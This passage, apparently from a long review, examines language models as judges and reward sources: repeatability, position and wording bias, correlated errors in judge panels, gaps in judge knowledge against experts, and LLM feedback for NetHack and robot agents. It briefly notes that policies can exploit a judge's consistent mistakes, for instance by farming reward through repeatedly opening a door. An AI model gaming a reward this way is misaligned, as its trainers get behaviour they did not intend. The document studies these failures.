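Judges are much less repeatable at higher temperatures, so developers can get most of this kind of consistency by lowering the temperature. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three of its runs in only 61.3% of cases. Norman and colleagues, who kept the temperature at zero, measured a test–retest score of 0.992 out of 1 for a small Qwen 3 model on the same benchmark. The two studies differed in other ways too, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested essay scoring,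 found that the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores.

Repeatability is also a poor guide to accuracy. The small Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, but it was right only 64.5% of the time on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but was right 96.4% of the time.

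Averaging several runs helps only if their errors differ. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 rationales sampled at higher temperatures, their judge agreed less with people. Averaging four rationales gave a result within 0.4 points of averaging 16, which suggests that little random error was left to cancel. The rationales themselves may have been worse. In one sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the judge credited a summary with naming a kitten's disease, when only the other summary had named it.

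### Swapping the order

Lee and colleagues also gave each judge the same two summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. The largest PaLM 2 did this on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Random choices would give 50%. In these cases the largest model nearly always picked the first summary, and the two smaller models nearly always picked the second.

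Position bias may explain most of the smallest model's poor agreement with people. Suppose that on the pairs where its choice changed with the order, the average of the two orders matched the human choice half the time. Its overall agreement of 62.7% would then mean that it matched people on about 79% of the other pairs. The same calculation gives 84% for the largest model, so the two models would be much closer on those pairs than they were overall.

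Verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped are more likely to be right, but many are still wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges were right on 60–69% of the JudgeBench pairs where swapping did not change their choice, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. The second range has to be near 50%, because a judge that changes its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

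Strong recent judges tend to be less affected by the order in which answers are shown. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from 50%. The difference was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and less than half a point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This measure can miss errors, since a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others may still pick each about half the time. The flip rate includes both kinds of error because it is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. The median judge flipped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

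A judge's position bias also varies from task to task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split by only 4 points. When it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict in 908 cases. It favoured the second summary in 794 of them and the first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position in that test, but it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test. So a developer can't rely on a published figure to correct for a judge's position bias, and is safer paying to run each comparison in both orders.

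### Changing the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of rewording a judge's instructions. They gave 880 items to 25 judges, running each item twice with one instruction and twice with another that had the same meaning. For example, they asked whether a statement was "factually correct" in one instruction and "accurate" in the other. To account for run-to-run noise, they subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical wording from its agreement across the two wordings.

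| Task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |
| Choose the better response | 4.5 points |
| Say whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |

Once the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the two largest losses were clearly above their threshold of 2 points. The coherence result matters for direct scoring, which uses such ratings as the reward. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating for every summary when the instruction stayed the same, but for only 66.8% of summaries when the instruction was reworded. The five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer, but this doesn't fully explain the loss, because coherence still showed the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two values.

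Developers usually keep one wording of the instruction for a whole training run, so the effect of the wording becomes a constant bias in the reward. Nobody will notice this bias without trying another wording. Varying the instruction turns some of it into noise, which averages out. That may be one reason Anthropic's researchers got a more robust reward model when they drew a new constitutional principle for each comparison.

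A judge's verdict sometimes stays the same when it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a rubric criterion and left the answer unchanged. An answer that meets a criterion should fail its opposite, so every verdict should have changed. Only 16.8% changed for answers written by Gemma, a Google model, and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. A language model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, although the researchers also checked them by hand. The result suggests that the judge often graded its general impression of the answer. Such a judge could give very stable verdicts when a criterion is reworded, because the criterion has little effect on its verdicts.

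### From agreement to accuracy

People agree with one another less often than a good judge agrees with itself. For Reddit summaries the rate was 73–77%, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. These rates are compatible with fairly accurate raters. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

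$$
a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right).
$$

With $a = 0.73$, each rater is right about 84% of the time, and with $a = 0.77$, about 87%. If five raters vote and each is right 84% of the time, the majority is right with probability

$$
\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j} \approx 0.97 .
$$

Another judge might also be right 84% of the time but make all its errors on one kind of item. For example, it might always prefer the summary that leaves out the writer's question, in the 16% of pairs where that matters. Its verdict on a given pair would never change, so collecting more verdicts on that pair would not improve accuracy.

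| Verdicts per item | Majority of independent raters | Same judge, always wrong on one kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% |
| 5 | 97% | 84% |
| 9 | 99% | 84% |

A reward model trained on human raters' labels averages out their errors, much as a vote does. If it were trained on labels from a language model judge that makes the same mistake every time, it would learn the mistake, and a policy in training could then exploit it.

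The same arithmetic shows why the 78% agreement between people and the judge that Lee and colleagues used is hard to interpret. If a human rater is right with probability $p$ and the judge with probability $s$, they agree with probability $sp + (1-s)(1-p)$. Even a perfect judge would agree with a rater who is right 84% of the time on only 84% of pairs, and 78% agreement with that rater would imply that the judge was right on 91%. But the 78%, unlike the human range of 73–77%, covers only pairs on which the rater was very sure, and people are probably more accurate on those. If raters were right on 95% of those pairs, 78% agreement would imply that the judge was right on only 81%.

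### Panels of judges

Several different models might make independent errors, which one model cannot. Different models used as judges reach different conclusions. Ayyagari checked 15 expected results of the form "this model beats that one". Twelve held up in every rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held up with every judge that tested them.

However, judges are often wrong about the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right 72.0% of the time,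 compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs.

A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If the errors of any two of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$
k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}
$$

votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Having the judges reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.456.

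Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in another panel, so ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges they tested, the ones a developer would most want to use.

People also tend to make the same errors as each other, so the 97% for a majority of five is too high. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions about pairs of sentences. By the formula, those figures imply correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine models on the same sets. Five people would then be equivalent to between 3.0 and 3.8 independent votes, and five models to about two. This comparison favours people, though, because a mistake made by most of the hundred raters would have counted as the right answer.

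### Noisy people and biased models

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. He is right about noise, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. People agree with each other 73% of the time and a judge agrees with itself 99% of the time, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the human one includes differences between people. In the *TaP* experiments, which measured people and models in the same way, the gap was only about ten points.

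The part about bias is harder to defend. Most of these studies treat the human verdict as correct by definition, so they can't detect an error that nearly everyone makes. People do share biases. In the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues took from MT-Bench, the annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Longer answers are often better, but length alone seems to win some votes, since the lead of the trained policies' summaries shrank when Lee and colleagues adjusted for length. Anthropic's early contractors tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests. Raters may also prefer an answer because it sounds confident or flatters them, and if nearly all of them do, hiring more raters won't remove the bias.

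Judges trained on human writing and human ratings could easily pick up the same preferences. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). This is hard to reconcile with the human votes. If people choose the longer response 70% of the time and a judge agrees with them on 85% of pairs, the judge must choose the longer response at least 55% of the time. The two studies did not use exactly the same pairs, but they shared enough to make it doubtful that judges have stopped favouring length.

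Measured against an independent answer key, bias varies greatly between models and tasks. The best judges were right on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, which leaves little room for bias, while several others were right on only about two-thirds. Essay scoring fits Lambert's rule better. The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* gave very repeatable scores, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of essays. Subtracting each judge's average harshness reduced the errors, but not to the human level.

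The rule is therefore a reasonable first guess about ordinary preference labels, but a poor one about strong models on questions with definite answers. Models also have some biases that people lack, such as a preference for their own output. A developer who has labels from both people and models can compare them, and a bias that only one side has will show up as a disagreement, but a bias they share will not.

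### Raters who want different things

The arithmetic so far has assumed that one response in each pair is better, but raters may instead have different tastes. Some readers of the young man's post, for example, would want a summary to mention his nerves, and others would rather have the practical details. If raters never make mistakes, but on every pair 84% prefer one response and 16% the other, two raters picked at random will still agree 73% of the time. The agreement rate therefore can't be used to tell differences in taste from carelessness. A majority vote removes mistakes when raters are careless, but it removes the minority's preferences when tastes differ.

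Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model will be biased if it ignores differences in its raters' values, attention and expertise. One common remedy gives each rater a reliability $b$, so that the rater prefers the first response with probability

$$
\sigma\big(b\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big).
$$

If the responses differ in reward by 1, a rater with $b = 2$ picks the better one 88% of the time and a rater with $b = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. A low $b$ works well for raters who aren't paying attention, but a careful rater with unusual values would also get one, and the reward model would give less weight to that person's choices. More recent methods let reliability vary with the type of question, or fit a personal reward function for each rater or group.

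These methods need labels from people who differ, and a single LLM judge doesn't provide them. Its soft labels are not a substitute, because a label of 0.6 could be an estimate that 60% of people would prefer the first response, or could only reflect uncertainty about which response is better. Disagreement within a panel of models isn't much more informative. Kohli found a correlation of only 0.30 between the nine judges' disagreement about a pair of sentences and people's disagreement about it.

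Developers sometimes need uniform judgment. The question of whether 780 mEq of bicarbonate is a safe dose has no minority view worth preserving, and a company that has decided how its assistant should treat legal questions wants the same rule applied every time. In those cases, variation among contractors is error, and a judge that applies the rule identically has an advantage.

For questions of taste or value, human labels record disagreement among raters, but ordinary RLHF does not preserve it in the policy. If 60% of raters prefer the first of two responses, the reward model learns a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by $e^{0.405/0.05}$, or about 3,300. The policy almost never produces the response that 40% of raters preferred, much as if it had been trained with a judge that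 always chose the other one. But a developer with the human labels can go back to them, see who disagreed, and train separate reward models or a policy that asks users what they want. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer must then decide whether the reward should represent the preferences of the average person, a particular group or each individual user.

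## Breadth of knowledge and its limits

Advocates of AI feedback say that a language model can supervise work that ordinary raters don't understand, because it has broader knowledge. Broader knowledge can mean having facts from many fields, being able to recognise a good answer, or being able to apply a stated standard to a particular case. A judge can have one of these abilities and lack another, so a developer needs to know which ones a task requires.

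### Facts, recognition and standards

For a judge comparing the two answers about the man with acidic blood, having the facts means knowing the bicarbonate formula and the danger of correcting acidity too fast. Recognising a good answer means noticing that the fluent reply recommending 780 mEq could harm the patient. Applying a standard means checking the reply against "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", which someone with no medical training could do.

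A model can have the knowledge to solve a problem and still fail to recognise a correct solution. In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve 88% of 42 programming problems from coding contests. When shown one correct and one faulty solution to each problem, both written by another model, it reliably picked the correct one only 64% of the time.

A model can also recognise what it is looking for but fail to apply the standard it was given. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a model to search job advertisements for evidence of communication skills. The instructions said that a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs of communication. The model didn't invent content, but it sometimes ignored this condition. Its verdicts were still sensible, since many people would agree that a mentor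 needs to communicate.

Finally, a correctly applied standard can still produce the wrong verdict if the model misunderstands the case. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had Llama 3.3 70B record simple attributes of each prompt and response, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants a procedure and whether the response is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turned these attributes into verdicts. One rule calls a refusal justified if the topic is sensitive and the user wants a procedure. If the model mistakes a student's chemistry question for a request for a procedure, the rule will reward an unjustified refusal. The method stores the attributes, so a person can find the mistake later.

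### When checking is easier than producing

The case for training on judgments instead of demonstrations depends on checking an answer being easier than producing one. This is true only when the answer comes with something that makes a mistake easy to expose. For example, someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order finds one at the 23rd attempt, but needs only one multiplication to check the claim that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Someone who doubts that 8,053 is prime, however, has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as finding it out in the first place.

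Language models show the same pattern. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared 16 judges with JEV, a cheap model that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. JEV stayed within about two points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks where a judge could read the verdict directly from the text, such as deciding whether a passage supports a statement. It fell behind by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the verdict. Within code, both models were almost always right when the bug was visible in the program text, but JEV trailed by 21 points on contest problems, where a judge has to trace what the program does.

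Tan and colleagues tested the idea directly by asking models to solve the problems that they had also judged.

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly | All subjects: solved | All subjects: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

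Judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in coding, and overall accuracy on the two tasks was similar. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in a mathematical solution are easier to spot. Their scoring is strict, because the judge saw each pair in both orders and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25%, close to Gemini's 26% on coding.

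The instructions also told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. This may partly explain why the overall scores are so close. A judge that works this way is largely solving the problem again, so seeing two candidate answers saves little of the work that makes checking attractive.

### Two years of JudgeBench scores

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from hard questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

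GPT-4o scored 50.9% on these pairs with a plain instruction and 56.6% when told to answer first. People still cite these results as evidence that language models judge poorly, but they are out of date because scores have since risen a lot. The current level varies across three studies that used different scoring rules.

| Judge | Original test (both orders must agree) | Spring 2026 (ties excluded) | September 2026 (one order, no written reasons) |
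|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 81.2% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.1% |

The spring figures come from Norman and colleagues and the September ones from Li, Miao and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores nine points lower in September than in the spring, and GPT-5.4 scores almost ten points higher, so small differences between models in this table mean little. A member of the September team re-examined the 69 pairs on which GPT-6 and JEV disagreed, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, so poor labels don't explain the GPT-6 result.

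A score of 93% shows that current judges can grade answers to questions that GPT-4o found difficult. They can probably solve most of those questions, so the score doesn't show how well they grade answers to questions they find difficult themselves. An older result suggests that they may do worse on those. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

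### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in business and finance. They paid financial professionals to write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. One question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. Under the simplified accounting rule for small leases, the company spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. The expense for April to December is therefore $7,875. The company has paid $3,000 of this and still owes $4,875. A judge that hasn't learned the rule could easily accept an answer that reports only the $3,000 payment.

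The researchers added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200. Three experts marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers that got no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the reference written by a person. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

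| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

The last column is good evidence that the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer because they lacked the answer, not because those questions are harder to grade. The same judges graded the same questions well once they had a correct answer to compare with. With a human reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o could without one.

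Asking a judge to write its own reference first helped on questions it could answer but made its grading worse on the others. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong, presumably because it graded against its own mistake. Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with an altered one. Errors in references are common in practice. Of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

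A developer doesn't always need an expert to write the reference answer. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and people checked gave a kappa of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for answers that people wrote. Checking an answer should take less than the hour that writing one took, but the checker still has to know the subject.

These judges date from 2024, and today's can answer many more of the questions. There may still be some they can't answer, and Krumdick and colleagues didn't test whether newer judges' grading also gets so much worse on those. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy has most to learn from questions it still gets wrong, and a judge of similar ability may get them wrong too.

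### Graders and physicians

The largest comparison of model graders with experts comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote its rubrics, which include criteria such as whether a reply sends the user to emergency care when needed. To test the model that applies these rubrics, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

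OpenAI measured the grader with *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". For each verdict, F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the grader's uses of that verdict that match the physician's and $R$ is the share of the physician's uses that the grader matches. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 responses and got 0.707.

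That is a moderate score, but physicians also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. Physicians gave different verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while uncertainty in the medicine itself had no such effect. A more knowledgeable grader would not help when the conversation lacks the patient history needed to judge the advice.

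*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several newer graders on 406 pairs of a HealthBench response and a criterion, and found none detectably better or worse than the physicians. The physicians scored 87.3%, but this came from so few comparisons that the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 93%.

Language models and people often agree more when the criteria leave less to interpret. For *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators and GPT-5.4-mini marked the same 3,864 items in simulated clinical sessions and agreed on 95.4% of them. All the responses came from one model, so the figure may not hold for responses from other models. In second-language teaching, the best judge in *L2-Bench* (2026) agreed with people on 91.1% of items, with a kappa of 0.75, when it had a reference to grade against. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and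 colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of judges in medicine. In those that compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially from task to task. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that works for discharge summaries will work for advice on mental health.

Studies in law more often measure whether model judges agree with each other. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used the official marking schemes from Brazilian examinations for magistrates. Four leading models graded answers from 23 models, including at least two of the judges, and ranked them in nearly the same order, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. They also gave nearly full marks to answers written by models that had seen the marking scheme. This shows that the judges reward answers that match the scheme, but not that they would give the same marks as a Brazilian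 examiner.

Judges can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with people. Choosing a judge by comparing it with experts is safer. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, had three legal experts grade at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law, then used the judge whose scores tracked the experts' most closely.

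### Who wrote the criteria

Lambert writes that reinforcement learning with rubrics now brings meaningful improvements in skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. A good rubric reduces what the judge has to know, because someone who knows the subject has done the difficult part before grading starts. The improvements therefore don't prove that language models know enough to supervise those fields. For example, a prompt for writing science rubrics, which Lambert reprints, requires every criterion to be self-contained so that non-experts don't have to look anything up.

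Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and a language model grades responses against them. A policy that improves under these criteria has learned partly from the physicians' knowledge, so its improvement doesn't show that the grading model's own knowledge would have been enough. Language models wrote Gunjal's rubrics, but the policies trained with them were weaker when those models had no reference answer to work from.

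The same distinction explains why extra information sometimes adds little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, giving JEV the response that a physician considered ideal raised its accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1%. The judges in *No Free Labels*, which had no criteria specifying what a correct answer must contain, gained far more from a reference.

A rubric can also look thorough but supply no knowledge. Another of Lambert's examples concerns a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The ten criteria require exactly five artefacts, from different cultures and periods, each with its significance and mysterious origins, in engaging language. The only reference to truth is the word "accurately", in a criterion about clarity. A judge that doesn't recognise an invented artefact could give full marks to a fictional list.

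People and models often write the criteria together, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, a model drafted criteria for 80 cases, a physician selected and edited them, and other clinicians reviewed the result. The reviewers' high acceptance rate reflects well on the physician's editing but doesn't measure the quality of the model's drafts, which the reviewers never saw.

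### What a text-trained judge lacks

A judge lacks information about events after its training ended, unless someone supplies it, and about anything people have never made public. No study seems to have isolated the effect of recent facts on judges. The closest evidence is a test by Li, Miao and colleagues of how well JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 detect false statements. When the judges had the source document, their verdicts matched 69% to 70% of the labels on summaries. On general answers without a source, their verdicts matched only 54% to 56% of human labels, close to chance, although the judges gave those verdicts an average probability of 91% to 96%.

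The two sets of texts differed in other ways, and some labels may be wrong. In another part of the same dataset, a person checked 26 items that JEV and GPT-6 had both apparently misjudged and found that the evidence didn't support the label for 24 of them. Even so, the high probabilities suggest that a judge may not signal when it lacks the information to decide. Developers can supply missing information, as with the medical judges Li, Li and colleagues describe, which first retrieve clinical guidelines, drug references or patient records. Lambert thinks developers generally don't need to train their own judge unless the task depends on a lot of private information.

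Skilled people also know things they can't fully put into words. An experienced lawyer, for example, may sense that an argument will fail before finding the reason. A model trained on text learns such skills only as far as people have written them down. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik performed on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the candidates' work, its marks differed substantially from those of the committee, which included experienced members of the chamber.

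The researchers attribute the difference to interpretation, which they think involves more than producing text. But the grader may have known too little Polish law, and all these models are now old. The high agreement in *L2-Bench* counts against the researchers' explanation, since teaching a language also takes practical skill. A good written reference seems to cover much of what a teacher would look for, at least in the parts of the job done in text.

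Law and medical practice differ from place to place, and the internet covers some places much better than others. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warned that general models often miss differences between legal systems unless the prompt explains them. Language may be a smaller obstacle for current models. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the clinical annotators on 96.1% of items in English and 94.7% in Chinese. Three judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were 7 to 11 points less accurate when the HealthBench response wasn't in English. But there were only 36 such cases, so the gap is about three or four verdicts per judge.

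Local standards are harder to test because the criteria may come from another country. A judge that reads Japanese perfectly can still grade by American clinical customs, so Japanese clinicians revised the criteria for *JHealthBench-L* instead of only translating them. Judges also differ in strictness. For every model in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge that the researchers had aligned with physicians.

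Of the gaps in a judge model's knowledge, developers are least likely to notice those concerning minority values. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to predict the full distribution of human verdicts on an item, but reports that suitable data is scarce because most datasets hold only one verdict per item. If a fifth of people would object to a response, about four in five such items will record no objection. A judge trained on these labels can learn the most common view, and it will score well for repeating that view when tested against the same kind of labels.

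## Language models as supervisors of agents in games and robots

A language model can grade an essay by reading it, but it learns very little from text about a robot arm's motor commands or a game-playing agent's key presses. Someone has to turn the behaviour into a form the model can assess, such as a caption, a list of coordinates, a picture or the source code of a simulator, and the model can't judge anything this translation leaves out.

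People also supervise agents in games and robots differently from how they supervise language models. To teach a robot, they usually steer it by remote control and record demonstrations, or write a reward function by hand. A single reward for finishing the task seldom works, because an untrained agent may never finish. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, called *reward shaping*, but they can easily reward the wrong thing. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% said the results were suboptimal. A language model has learned from text that keys open doors and that you must grasp a cup before lifting it, so it may be able to identify what counts as progress.

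### A robot, a fruit and a cat

Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* describes a personal project, with a budget of about $100, that covers the whole process on a small scale. A simulated home of 14 by 12 tiles contains a robot, a piece of fruit and a cat. If the robot moves onto the cat's tile, the cat dies and leaves a bloodstain. The robot earns a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/100$ for reaching the fruit at step $t$, so a ten-step trip earns 0.91, and it earns nothing if 100 steps pass first. The cat starts roughly between the robot and the fruit. A policy trained on this reward found the fruit in 99.0% of episodes, but the cat survived in only 37.6%.

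Whittingham then sent pictures of 10,000 of these episodes to GPT-4o-mini, for a total of $20. The prompt introduced a domestic robot, included questions about what happened and whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, and ended with a request for a yes or no. It didn't mention the cat. The model answered no for 6,052 of the 6,240 episodes in which the cat died and yes for 3,748 of the 3,760 in which it lived.

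Training took about a million episodes. Judging them all at the same price would have cost $2,000, and judging them one at a time, at three to six seconds each, would have taken five to ten weeks. Whittingham instead trained a reward model on the 10,000 verdicts, and it predicted verdicts it had not seen with 97.6% accuracy. Under the new reward scheme, the agent was still rewarded for reaching the fruit, but only if the reward model predicted approval of the whole episode. If an approved episode ran out of time, the agent received a small reward, which Whittingham raised from 0.01 to 0.1 for a second round of training.

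| | Rewarded for the fruit only | First round with feedback | Second round with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat survives | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot finds the fruit | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| Average steps | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

A programmer could probably have got the same result by subtracting a point whenever the robot and the cat shared a tile. The language model's advantage is that nobody had to think of the cat in advance. The grid also made the reward model's task easy, because the cat's position was supplied as a separate layer of data. Whittingham suspects the model simply learned to detect when the cat and the robot overlapped.

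GPT-4o-mini's mistakes usually came from misreading the pictures. It approved 188 of the deaths (3.0%), often because it mistook the bloodstain for a spill that the robot might be trying to clean up. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, because the earlier pictures showed a cat on that spot.

The wording of the prompt caused a larger problem. In one version, Whittingham asked whether the robot's actions "violate" human values, instead of whether they align with them, and nearly all the feedback was negative. This skew was obvious, but a rewording that changed only a tenth of the verdicts could have affected the reward without anyone noticing.

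### Judging from words

NetHack is a dungeon exploration game that prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these messages as captions for the screens. They collected screens from agents of varying skill and gave pairs of messages to Llama 2, an open language model. They prompted it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose one or neither. They then used these choices to train a reward model to score messages. When Llama 2 chose neither, the training moved the two messages' scores closer together.

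The agent then played the game and received a reward for each message $m$ it saw:

$$
r_{\text{int}}(m) =
\begin{cases}
r_\phi(m)\,/\,N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $r_\phi(m)$ is the reward model's score and $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which are noisy. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly repeats lose value; if it is 1, a message's third appearance earns a third as much as its first. Without this division, an agent could keep collecting reward by repeatedly opening and closing one door.

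Agents trained only on this reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. The score rewards descending and collecting gold, so agents trained on it hurried down to monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on Llama's preferences killed more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. Combining the two rewards gave the best scores. In tasks that reward an agent only for reaching the third or fourth level, agents never succeeded without Llama's feedback but made real progress with it.

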